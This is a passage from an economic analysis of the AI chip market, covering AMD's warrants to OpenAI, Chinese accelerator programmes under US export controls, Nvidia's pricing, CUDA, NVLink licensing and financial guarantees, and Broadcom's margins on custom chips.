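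The warrant works as a discount. At an illustrative share price of $200, 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion, or $5.3 billion per gigawatt. That is about a tenth of The Next Platform's $50 billion estimate for a gigawatt of Nvidia-based data centre. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company.

A warrant also changes the customer's incentives in a way that a lower price would not. In Grossman and Hart's model, people invest more in a relationship when they own more of what it produces. OpenAI's engineers can make AMD's chips more useful by writing software for them, and if that brings AMD new customers, OpenAI's AMD shares gain value.

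Sponsorship gives the buyer an alternative to Nvidia without the cost of designing a chip. If an AMD chip cost $50,000 and did 80% as much work as Nvidia's, a buyer would pay Nvidia no more than $62,500 per chip. If the buyer also received a warrant worth $5,000 per AMD chip, it would pay Nvidia no more than $56,250. The buyer still pays AMD's margin, which it would avoid by designing its own chip. Other companies can also benefit from the sponsorship because AMD sells to anyone, while OpenAI has no plans to sell its own chip, Jalapeño.

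The shares can also distort a buyer's choices. When OpenAI is close to a purchase milestone, it might order AMD chips to earn its next block of shares even if another chip were better. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What it costs to keep several suppliers

Each kind of chip needs its own kernels, testing and engineers, and Anthropic would have to add these for a chip of its own. Forlini reported that Anthropic told investors the software it uses to spread work across Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs took "years of significant investment to build".

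This cost depends little on how much computing a company buys. Suppose that supporting three extra kinds of chip costs $900 million a year and gets the buyer 10% off its computing bill. Anthropic, at $22 billion a year, would save $2.2 billion, for a net gain of $1.3 billion. A developer that spends $1 billion would save $100 million, for a net loss of $800 million. If AI agents can write most of the kernels, as Codex reportedly does for Jalapeño, smaller developers could afford a second or third kind of chip.

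Having several suppliers also makes Anthropic less dependent on any one competitor. Its three cloud suppliers sell competing AI models or services, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders. Anthropic also has more places to look for capacity during a shortage, which may be worth more than any discount.

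Anthropic is trying to depend less on cloud companies through Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease data centres from partners that provide the land, power and buildings. Tan expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to run their own data centres eventually, and described them as becoming hyperscalers "in their own right". If he is right, the two developers will find it easier to justify having their own chips, because they will no longer have to persuade a cloud company to install them.

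## Chinese technology companies under export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. As a result, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance often can't buy Nvidia's newest chips, which OpenAI and Anthropic can buy if they have the money and Nvidia has the supply. The Chinese government has also at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that the United States still allowed.

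### What Nvidia could sell in China

The first US export controls kept Nvidia's best chips of the time, the A100 and H100, out of China. Nvidia designed weaker versions that met the limits, and the US government later banned those too.

| Chip | On sale in China | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| A800, a version of the A100 | October 2022 to October 2023 | about $10,000 |
| H800, a version of the H100 | late 2022 to October 2023 | $25,000–35,000 |
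| H20, a much weaker chip of the H100's generation | February 2024 to April 2025 | $10,000–15,000 |

Chips designed for China made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales while they were legal.

In July 2025 the US government said it would license Nvidia's H20 again, but Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from ordering it. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the Chinese authorities had told customs officers to block the H200, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch. ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026) reports that in August Baidu still saw good prospects for its own chips because local buyers would have no alternatives.

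### Baidu and the Kunlun chips

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, set up a team to work on AI accelerators in 2011, long before the export controls. It showed its first Kunlun chip in 2018 and used the chips widely from 2020. Its founder, Robin Li, gave price as the reason for making its own chips. *AI时代，百度终于押对了？* (伯虎财经, 2026) quotes him as saying that a bought chip cost $10,000 and that Baidu could make one for 20,000 yuan, or about $2,900.

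Li's figures leave out the design cost. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip subsidiary, shipped about 116,000 chips in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 中金在线's *昆仑芯IPO* (2026), an article on a Chinese investor site. With the illustrative $500 million design cost from Section 2, a run of that size would pay for itself only if each chip did at least 72% of the work of the $10,000 chip.

Kunlunxin's main product, the P800, went into mass production in 2024 as a rival to the A800. If it matches the A800's arithmetic speed, about a third of an H100's, Kunlunxin's entire 2025 output was equivalent to roughly 37,000 H100s. Google's TPUs total almost 4 million H100-equivalents.

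Baidu built a cluster of 32,000 P800 chips and says it trained an important version of its Ernie 5.1 model entirely on Chinese hardware. According to 中金在线, Samsung manufactures the P800 on a 7-nanometre process.

Outside customers accounted for about 40% of Kunlunxin's revenue in 2025, according to investment-bank estimates in 降噪NoNoise (2026), *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？*. These customers include China Merchants Bank, the carmaker Geely and the power company China Southern Power Grid. A Kunlunxin executive has since said that outside business exceeds supplies to Baidu. China Mobile placed the largest known order, worth around a billion yuan, a month after one of its investment arms bought shares in Kunlunxin.

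Baidu's chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026 and began preparing for a second listing in Shanghai in May. The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026) repeats a report by The Information that the target valuation was US$50 billion, more than Baidu was worth at the time. A year earlier, investors had valued Kunlunxin at about $3 billion.

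The same report said that Kunlunxin had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as their shares. An investor told 降噪NoNoise that this was a statement of intent with no deadline. The arrangement resembles AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta, which also tie a stake in the chip company to chip orders, but AMD gave its customers the shares almost free, while Kunlunxin's investors would pay for theirs. Such orders are poor evidence of demand, since some buyers may want the shares more than the chips. If investors took $1 billion of shares, the terms would call for $3–7 billion of chip orders, roughly three to six times the revenue that JPMorgan forecast for Kunlunxin in 2026.

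### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, shipped about 265,000 accelerators in 2025, more than twice as many as Kunlunxin. Alibaba also started before the controls, with a 2019 inference chip that TSMC manufactured. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a Chinese company was making Alibaba's newer accelerator.

Customers outside Alibaba mostly use T-Head's chips by renting them from Alibaba Cloud, as AWS customers do with Trainium. At least one company, the telecoms operator China Unicom, has T-Head accelerators in its own data centre, as Chinese state television showed in September 2025. In January 2026 Alibaba was reportedly considering a separate listing for T-Head, which would give the subsidiary a stronger reason to seek its own customers.

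ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the latest of the three to design an accelerator, and its plans are the hardest to confirm. In 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was working with Broadcom on a 5-nanometre chip that TSMC would manufacture. In February 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung to make an inference chip and planned to produce at least 100,000 that year. ByteDance called the information about its chip project inaccurate without saying what was wrong.

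ByteDance has no known outside customers for its own chip, but it is a very large buyer of other companies' chips. 降噪NoNoise names it as a major customer of Cambricon, an independent Chinese chip designer, and warns that ByteDance's own chip could eventually hurt Cambricon's sales. ByteDance has also reportedly considered buying from Kunlunxin. Even an unfinished design could therefore help ByteDance negotiate with Chinese suppliers, though not with Nvidia.

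### Huawei, the merchant supplier

Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, is the largest Chinese seller of accelerators, with a line called Ascend. IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, of which Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million.

| Supplier | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share of all cards | Share of Chinese-made cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | – |
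| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 49% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 6.6% | 16% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 2.9% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 2.9% | 7% |

I would not read Nvidia's 55% as its share of computing capacity.

Buying 2.2 million H20s would have cost at least $22 billion, but Epoch AI puts H20 sales in spring 2025, just before the ban, at only $4.6 billion. IDC's count therefore probably includes many cheaper cards, and perhaps chips that reached China by other routes.

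Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance have several reasons to avoid relying on Huawei, which could in principle supply AI chips in China as Nvidia does elsewhere. Huawei's cloud business competes with Alibaba's and Baidu's, so relying on its Ascend chips would make them dependent on a rival for their scarcest input. Ascend also has its own programming tools, so moving from Nvidia's software to Huawei's would take work and still leave the companies dependent on another seller. In May 2025 the American government warned that using Ascend chips could break its export rules, which matters most to companies with a lot of foreign business, such as ByteDance.

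A buyer that can't get enough chips from Huawei or Cambricon also has a reason to order its own, even if Huawei's are better. 降噪NoNoise reports that Huawei's Ascend chips were out of stock for a time. Customers' advance payments to Cambricon rose from 1 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 396 million three months later.

These programmes have made the Chinese side of the market less concentrated than the world market. Counting only Chinese-made cards, the concentration index is about 2,800, compared with a minimum of 7,396 for accelerators worldwide. But the index covers only chip designers, several of which depend on the same factories.

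### Why manufacturing is the limit

Chinese companies can hire good chip designers and use design partners to fill gaps, but they have much more trouble finding a manufacturer. TSMC stopped making AI chips at 7 nanometres or finer for Chinese customers in November 2024, according to Reuters. Since January 2025, American rules have presumed that an advanced processor made for a Chinese designer is a restricted AI chip, unless an approved company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That threshold allows phone chips but blocks most large accelerators.

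The main alternative is SMIC, China's largest foundry. ASML has never been allowed to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so SMIC prints 7-nanometre circuits with older equipment, exposing the finest layers several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce errors. A wafer with room for 60 dies yields 36 accelerators if 60% of the dies work, but only 18 if 30% do, which halves the output of a foundry with a fixed number of machines.

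High-bandwidth memory is the other shortage. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is still trying to catch up with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Those three companies can't meet demand outside China either. Slower memory particularly slows inference, so a Chinese accelerator with respectable arithmetic speed but old memory can have a low *q* for inference.

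When Huawei, Alibaba and Cambricon compete for the same wafers and memory, another good design changes who gets the chips but adds few to the total. This is a severe form of the capacity problem described in Section 2. A chip made at Samsung does add to the total because its wafers come from outside China, which may be why Baidu and ByteDance have both reportedly turned to Samsung. Samsung also makes high-bandwidth memory. But Baidu's P800 entered production before the January 2025 rules, so it is weak evidence of how many large accelerators Samsung can still supply.

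Kunlunxin's M100 inference chip is an example of how slowly new supply can arrive. 中金在线 dated its launch to early 2026. In November, Baidu said it expected the chip to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). Baidu gave no reason for the timing, but weak demand is an unlikely cause, since its revenue from renting out GPU computing had risen 191% in a year.

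### Whether the chips would survive an open market

Export controls make it worthwhile to build chips that are much worse than Nvidia's. On Li's figures, if a custom chip does only a quarter of the work of a $10,000 Nvidia chip, the four needed to replace it cost $11,600, so no company that could buy from Nvidia would build them. But if the Nvidia chip is unavailable and its work would bring in $20,000, the four custom chips make a profit of $8,400. Google's and Amazon's chips had to be cheaper than Nvidia's for the same work, while a Chinese company's may only have to bring in more than they cost.

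If Washington and Beijing both allowed free sales tomorrow, a buyer using that chip would earn $1,600 less for each Nvidia chip it replaced. The buyer might keep it anyway as insurance. Suppose the buyer needs the work of 100,000 Nvidia chips a year. With Nvidia it earns $1 billion in a year when sales are open and nothing when they are closed. With its own chips it earns $840 million every year, excluding the design cost it has already paid. The custom chip is the better choice if the chance of a closed year is above 16%. Three times between October 2022 and April 2025, Washington cut off Nvidia chips that Chinese companies were buying, so a cautious buyer would put the risk above 16%.

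The example overstates the case for the custom chip in two ways. First, a buyer that loses access to Nvidia chips could still turn to Huawei, draw on a stockpile or rent computing abroad, so it would not lose everything in a closed year. Second, replacing 100,000 Nvidia chips at that *q* would take 400,000 custom ones, more than Alibaba and Baidu together shipped in 2025.

Actual prices suggest that Kunlun is better placed than the chip in the example. Bank estimates cited by 降噪NoNoise put Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue at 3.5 billion yuan, or about $4,300 per card shipped. Epoch AI's average price for 2025 is about $11,400 for the H20 and $25,600 for the H100 and H200 together. Leaving out power, networking and software, a Kunlun card at $4,300 would be worth buying if it did 38% of an H20's work or 17% of an H200's. But the revenue figure is uncertain. JPMorgan's forecast of a sixfold rise to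 $1.1 billion in 2026 implies only about $180 million in 2025, or $1,600 a card, which is less than Li said a chip cost to make.

If export controls were eased, Chinese companies would probably keep running the chips they had already installed. Matsuoka estimates that reading a petabyte from memory costs about $0.054 on an H100 that is already paid off and about $0.174 on a newly bought Nvidia GB300. An installed Kunlun or T-Head chip would likewise be worth keeping alongside a new H200, provided there is power for both. Chinese chipmakers would be more likely to lose new orders, especially from private companies such as Geely that are free to choose on price. State-owned China Mobile and China Southern Power Grid would probably keep buying Chinese chips for as long as Beijing wanted them to.

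Alibaba and Baidu both began designing chips while they could still buy Nvidia's best, and both have cloud services and AI models that can use their own chips. In an open market, their programmes would probably survive as partial integration, with the companies running cheap inference on their own chips and training on Nvidia hardware. Kunlunxin's $50 billion valuation would be harder to defend, since it assumes fast-growing sales to outsiders who currently have few alternatives. ByteDance would lose the least by stopping because its programme is the newest, but its need for chips is among the largest. If its chip reaches production at a foundry outside China, volume alone could justify the design cost.

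## How Nvidia has responded

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta still buy from Nvidia while they design chips to replace some of those purchases. By Katz's argument, Nvidia should cut its price to customers like these. It could also improve its products faster than they can, or use software, contracts and money to make it harder for them to switch. Nvidia has not visibly cut its prices, but it has used nearly all of the other methods.

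### Prices and margins

If large customers are winning large discounts, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, should fall. The table compares the margin for the same quarter in four successive years.

| Quarter to late October | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $18.1 billion | 75% |
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
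| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |

The 2023 margin comes from the investment research firm Morningstar and is slightly high because it leaves out some costs. Nvidia (2025) reported the next two. Nvidia announced the latest on 17 November 2026, along with net income of $65.3 billion. For full financial years, which end in January, the margin was 72.7% in 2024, 75.0% in 2025 and 71.1% in 2026. The 2026 margin would have been about 73% without a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips meant for China.

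Nvidia's margin hardly moved over three years in which its revenue grew more than sixfold and Google and Amazon installed their own chips in large numbers. That rules out large discounts for all customers, but not smaller ones for a few. Nvidia's five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. If they had all received a 10% discount, Nvidia would collect $95 for goods it used to sell for $100. With production costs unchanged at $25, its margin would have slipped only from 75% to 73.7%, and slightly higher prices for other customers could have offset the drop.

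Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that all customers pay the same price, according to 东方财富网. She said scarce chips go first to customers whose data centres and funding are ready. If she is right, a company with a working chip of its own doesn't get a lower list price, contrary to the prediction in Section 2. Kress has reason to say this, because admitting to discounts would lead every other customer to ask for one.

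CFi.CN reported in August 2026 that prices of servers with Nvidia chips had risen more than 15%. Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, were paying up to twice the original price, and that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Cloud companies set those rents, but the increases suggest that Nvidia could charge more than it does.

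Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 and then recover to 72–73% in the following financial year. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* attributes the drop to the sharp rise in memory prices. Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* forecasts that the recovery will come from price changes.

Judging by its forecast, Nvidia seems to be planning to pass on the extra memory cost without a mark-up, which would keep its profit per system the same. At a margin of 74.8%, goods that Nvidia sells for $100 cost it $25.20 to produce. A margin of 71.5% at the same price means the cost has risen to $28.50. If Nvidia raises the price by the extra $3.30, it still earns $74.80, and its margin is 72.4%, which is within the forecast range. To get back to 74.8%, it would have to raise the price by 13%. Changes in its product mix could produce the same numbers,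 however.

The shortage makes Nvidia's current pricing a weak test of the buyers' power. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%. Nvidia had described the earlier forecast as limited by supply, so it had little need to offer discounts. Kress did not rule out changing prices later if competition requires it.

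### A new generation every year

Nvidia used to release a new generation of data-centre GPU about every two years, with the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, but now does so about every year. Vera Rubin began shipping in volume in 2026 and brought in nearly $20 billion in its first full quarter. Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

The faster cycle also hurts custom chips that arrive on time. Under the two-year cycle, a chip that launched with a *q* of 0.90 kept it for two years. Now its *q* drops to 0.69 after one year if Nvidia improves by 30%, as in the late-chip example in the Microsoft section. A buyer can respond by releasing chips more often, as Meta does, but then it pays for more designs.

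Nvidia can afford the pace more easily than its customers can. Its operating expenses, which include research for every product, were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter. That amount would pay for 18 chip designs at $500 million each, but it was only 8% of revenue.

Nvidia has also moved from selling chips to selling whole racks, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs with processors, cooling and networking. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that networking revenue rose 162% in a year to $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, while processor revenue rose 56%. Networking grew from about 10% of data-centre revenue to 16%. A company that wants to replace such a rack has to match its networking as well as its chips, which raises the company's design costs or makes it more dependent on a design partner.

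In December 2025 Nvidia also licensed technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips generate text very quickly because they keep the model in memory on the processor itself. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion, or forty times the illustrative cost of a chip design. The licence was non-exclusive, but Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, moved to Nvidia along with other staff. A year later Amazon announced its own chip with on-processor memory, the Trainium3SR.

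### CUDA and the cost of leaving

Nvidia released CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, in 2007. CUDA runs only on Nvidia hardware and includes many ready-made kernels that Nvidia's engineers have tuned over the years. *Why Alphabet and Amazon Will Always Need Nvidia* (Sirois, 2026) gives CUDA as a main reason that cloud companies with their own chips keep buying Nvidia's GPUs, because most AI developers write for CUDA and the cloud companies have to offer what developers ask for. The article is investor commentary, but Google's and Amazon's purchases are consistent with its argument.

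Many developers never write CUDA code themselves. They use PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's kernels for them, and PyTorch now runs on TPUs and Trainium. Switching from Nvidia is harder for companies that have written their own kernels to get the most out of each chip.

The cost of moving software to another chip is largely one-off, so it protects Nvidia much better against losing small customers than large ones. Suppose the move costs a company $20 million. The table shows how much more Nvidia could charge per chip before the move paid for itself, if the other chip were equally good.

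| Chips the company needs | Extra price Nvidia could charge per chip | The same, if AI agents cut the cost of moving by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $20 |

The cost of moving off CUDA does little to deter a company that needs 100,000 chips. Slower software after the move matters more, because its cost grows with the number of chips. If the company's programs run 10% slower on the new hardware, it needs 11% more chips at any scale.

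It is uncertain whether AI agents cut the cost by anything close to 90%. Amazon's engineers as well as agents helped Reactor move to Trainium, so its case doesn't show how much the agents saved. Codex's work on Jalapeño suggests that agents can also reduce the loss of speed. Agents have probably already made it much easier to get a program running on another chip, and somewhat easier to make it run well. Small companies that will never design a chip would gain most, so the main effect would be to bring customers to Google and Amazon.

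Nvidia is also trying to secure a place in the tools developers use above the level of CUDA. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models, used by more than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies. Kress said the deal would make AI more open. But Hugging Face's software also supports TPUs and Trainium, which compete with Nvidia's chips. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner decides whatever the contracts leave open, which here would include how much effort goes into supporting those competing chips.

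### Licensing the links

NVLink is the connection that lets the GPUs in a rack exchange data fast enough to work on one model together. In May 2025 Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, a programme that licenses the link to other chip designers. Its first partners included Marvell, MediaTek and Alchip, which also help Google and Amazon with their chips. At launch Nvidia said customers could connect their own accelerators to an Nvidia processor, or their own processors to Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon said in December 2025 that its Trainium4 chip would support the link.

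Nvidia probably licenses NVLink, even though this makes custom chips easier to build, because some customers will use their own accelerators anyway and it would rather sell them the rest of the rack than nothing. Suppose networking is 16% of what a customer spends on Nvidia's systems and earns the same margin as the GPUs. For every $100 of spending that the customer moves to its own accelerators, Nvidia loses $100 of sales without NVLink and $84 with it. The licence therefore leaves Nvidia better off as long as it increases the amount of work that moves to custom chips by less than about 19%.

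The customer gets a fast, proven link without designing one, but it takes on a new dependence on Nvidia. It would have to redesign part of its chip to leave NVLink, so by the hold-up argument Nvidia could ask for more when the next version is due.

### Money for suppliers and customers

Nvidia had committed $540 billion to its suppliers and customers by November 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Commitments to suppliers made up $390 billion of that, up from $279 billion three months earlier.

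Nvidia's reported results and forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion for the current financial year and, if revenue grows 75%, about $740 billion for the next. At a margin of 72.5%, next year's products would cost about $204 billion to make. By this estimate, Nvidia has ordered nearly two years of supplies at next year's rate.

These orders leave less supply for companies making their own chips, and Nvidia can usually afford to outbid them. Suppose a custom chip and a merchant chip need the same memory and packaging. Nvidia can use those parts to make a chip it sells for $68,000, as in the Section 2 example. A buyer whose custom chip has a *q* of 0.8 would use them to avoid buying $54,400 worth of merchant chips. If their other costs are equal, Nvidia can offer up to $13,600 more for the parts. Suppliers may not sell to the highest bidder, but this difference puts a company with a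 mediocre custom chip in a weak position during a shortage. If demand falls, however, Nvidia may still have to pay for much of what it has ordered.

Nvidia has also invested in its customers. In September 2025 it announced a partnership under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, as Quiver Quantitative notes. It also announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were installed. Nvidia then put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. It had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

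Unlike AMD's warrants, Nvidia's investments in its customers give them no discount unless Nvidia overpays, because it gets shares in return. The money matters most when a customer could not otherwise afford the chips. The investments can also be profitable. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia earned $58.3 billion after tax, more than its operating income of $53.5 billion. The difference must have come from outside its normal business, most likely from a rise in the value of its shares in other companies.

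The largest sums are now guarantees. When a company borrows to build a data centre for an AI developer, Nvidia can promise to cover some of the payments if the developer misses them, so that lenders accept a lower interest rate. Its guarantees came to $118 billion in November. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* describes credit support of up to $105 billion for a single OpenAI campus in Ohio. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia first considered a $250 billion plan for that project and cut it to $120 billion, and that Kress had pushed back against Jensen Huang's multibillion-dollar AI investments. Huang resigned as chief executive that month, and Kress took over until the board finds a successor.

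A guarantee can act as a discount that doesn't appear in the price of a chip. On $100 billion of borrowing, an interest rate two percentage points lower saves the borrower $2 billion a year. Microsoft or Google would gain little because lenders already trust them. The benefit goes to developers and small cloud companies, most of which can't make their own chips. Section 2 predicted instead that the companies able to make chips would get the better terms. OpenAI is an exception, since it has both a chip and the largest guarantee.

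Supporting small cloud companies also gives Nvidia more customers that aren't designing chips to replace its own. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) lists $36 billion of future payments under agreements with AI cloud companies, and $20 billion for data-centre leases of about fifteen years that Nvidia expects to transfer to other companies. In the latest quarter, hyperscalers bought $60 billion of its data-centre products, while AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47 billion, or 44% of the total.

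The guarantees total less than two quarters of Nvidia's net income, so it could survive paying them. But it would probably have to pay when demand for AI was falling, just as its own sales dropped and its orders to suppliers came due.

### "Too expensive even if free"

Huang's argument about free chips applies to a site with a fixed supply of electricity, where a less efficient chip earns less revenue. If the lost revenue is greater than the price of Nvidia's equipment, the owner would be better off buying from Nvidia than taking the rival chip for free.

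Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion, The Next Platform's rough figure, and that $35 billion of this is for Nvidia's equipment and $15 billion for the building and power supply. Electricity adds about $3.3 billion over five years at 7.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, in the middle of the range for American industry that Litowitz and colleagues give. The owner pays for the building and the electricity whichever chip it chooses. If *R* is the site's revenue over five years with Nvidia's equipment, and *H* is the price of that equipment, the free chip is the better choice only when its output per watt, as a share of Nvidia's, is greater than

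$$1 - \frac{H}{R}$$

| Revenue over five years with Nvidia equipment | Profit with Nvidia equipment | Output per watt at which a free rival does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| $58 billion | $5 billion | 40% of Nvidia's |
| $100 billion | $47 billion | 65% |
| $291 billion | $238 billion | 88% |

The first and last rows use the revenue assumptions from the Microsoft section. In the last row, Huang's claim holds for any chip with less than 88% of Nvidia's output per watt. The example favors the rival because it also treats the servers and networking as free.

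The argument is much weaker when the owner can get more power. The owner can make up for an inefficient chip by building more sites, so only the cost per unit of computing matters. A free chip is cheaper overall than Nvidia's if it has more than about 34% of Nvidia's output per watt, however valuable the computing is. Below that, the extra buildings and electricity cost more than Nvidia's equipment.

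It also fails when the rival chip is at least as efficient as Nvidia's, as Jalapeño was in the tests by Shan and colleagues. If that holds up in real use, the power limit gives OpenAI a reason to use its own chip.

The argument also doesn't apply to a buyer that can't get enough Nvidia chips, because its alternative to custom chips is an empty building it has already paid for. On The Next Platform's figures, the equipment for a gigawatt of custom chips would cost about $22 billion. At the lowest revenue in the table, installing it would be worthwhile if it had more than about 44% of Nvidia's output per watt. Rents for Hopper GPUs suggest that many buyers can't get enough Nvidia chips. If power were the only shortage, owners would be replacing these old and relatively inefficient chips with new ones, and few customers would renew their rentals at up to double the price.

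Huang also argued that rivals' chips are too specialised, and called many of them "inference-specific chips for one cloud or one service". If a custom chip is as efficient as Nvidia's but has enough suitable work for only 60% of the day, while a GPU stays busy for 90%, the custom chip's effective output is two-thirds of the GPU's. This matters much more to a cloud company with many kinds of customer than to Google or Meta, which have steady work of their own to fill their chips.

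### Competition authorities

Regulators in several countries have investigated whether Nvidia's dominance lets it treat customers unfairly. French officials searched its offices in September 2023, and Reuters reported the following July that they planned to charge the company. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the American Department of Justice had sent Nvidia a subpoena, in an inquiry partly about whether it penalises customers that don't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia denied receiving one. Neither authority had brought a public case by the end of 2025.

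In December 2024 China's market regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions China set in 2020 for its purchase of Mellanox, the source of much of its networking business. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated Chinese competition law, and continued the investigation. The dispute over chip exports makes it hard to judge how much of the case is about competition.

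Allocation may be the hardest practice for a regulator to assess. During a shortage, Nvidia could reward a loyal customer by delivering chips earlier, without changing the price. Kress's rule that chips go first to customers whose data centres and funding are ready is a reasonable way to share out scarce supply. But Nvidia's guarantees help some customers get that funding, so Nvidia has some influence over who is ready.

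## Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers, who supply every designer

A company that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own stops paying Nvidia's mark-up, but it still buys from the foundry and memory makers that supply Nvidia, and it usually pays a design partner as well. How much it saves depends on what these suppliers charge and how much they are willing to supply.

### What each supplier gets from one chip

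Nvidia's B200 and Google's Ironwood TPU are easy to compare because each carries 192 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the main parts of the B200's cost. The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's Ironwood estimates and memory price of $14–17 per gigabyte.

| Recipient | Nvidia B200 | Google Ironwood TPU |
|---|---|---|
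| Memory makers | $2,700–3,300 | $2,700–3,300 |
| TSMC and suppliers of other parts | $3,100–3,700 | $1,300–2,800 |
| Total production cost | about $6,400 | $4,600–5,500 |
| Gross profit of Nvidia or Broadcom | about $25,600 | about $7,000 (range $2,500–8,400) |
| Price to the buyer | about $32,000 | about $12,000 (reports range from $8,000 to $13,000) |

The B200's price is inferred from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia keeps about 80% of it. Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, where its margin is probably lower.

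About $1,100 of the B200's cost is for packaging and less than $1,000 is for the processor dies. Much of the remainder is waste, because the dies and memory in a package that fails its tests are lost. Epoch AI assumes that 65–95% of B200 packages pass. If 80% pass, Nvidia has to pay for five sets of dies and memory to get four working chips, which adds nearly $1,000 to the cost of each. TPUs use a simpler form of CoWoS packaging, and 95–99% of those packages pass.

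Suppose an Ironwood does 80% of a B200's work, so Google needs five of them to replace four B200s. Google pays $60,000 instead of $128,000, and Nvidia loses about $102,000 of gross profit. Google keeps $68,000 of that, and Broadcom gets about $35,000. The memory makers gain about $3,000 because Google needs a fifth set of memory, while TSMC and the other parts suppliers together lose about the same amount.

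On these estimates, Google keeps two-thirds of what Nvidia used to earn. The calculation excludes design, networking and power costs, and uses memory prices from before the 2026 shortage.

### Broadcom's mark-up

Broadcom is the largest design partner. Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter to 2 August 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Custom accelerators made up 73% of this and networking most of the rest, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the company's call with analysts. Broadcom expects AI revenue of $58 billion for the financial year ending in November 2026, $115 billion for the next and $230 billion for the one after. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company had secured enough wafers, memory and other parts to meet these targets.

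Broadcom doesn't publish its gross margin on custom chips. Its finance chief, Amie Thuener, first told analysts that the whole chip division had a margin of 76%, then corrected the figure to 67%. The accounts support the lower figure. Broadcom's gross profit was $22.2 billion on the measure it uses for its forecasts, which excludes some costs. Software contributed $8.2 billion of that at a 94% margin, so chips earned the remaining $14 billion on sales of $20.8 billion, a margin of about 67%.

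Broadcom's forecast for the following quarter gives a better idea of the margin on its AI chips. The company expected chip revenue to rise by $5.3 billion, nearly all of it from AI, and its overall margin to fall to 73%. If software kept its 94% margin, gross profit on chips would rise by about $3.3 billion, or about 62% of the additional sales. Because the forecast is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 59% to 65%. Networking chips probably have higher margins than custom accelerators, so Epoch AI's estimate of 60% for TPUs looks about right.

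Little of the difference between Broadcom's price and its cost goes to paying its engineers. The chip division's operating expenses were $1.2 billion, or 6% of its revenue, which left it an operating margin of 61%.

Thuener attributed the falling gross margin to the growing amount of memory in each chip. Broadcom buys this memory and resells it as part of the accelerator, apparently at a smaller mark-up than it earns on its own work.

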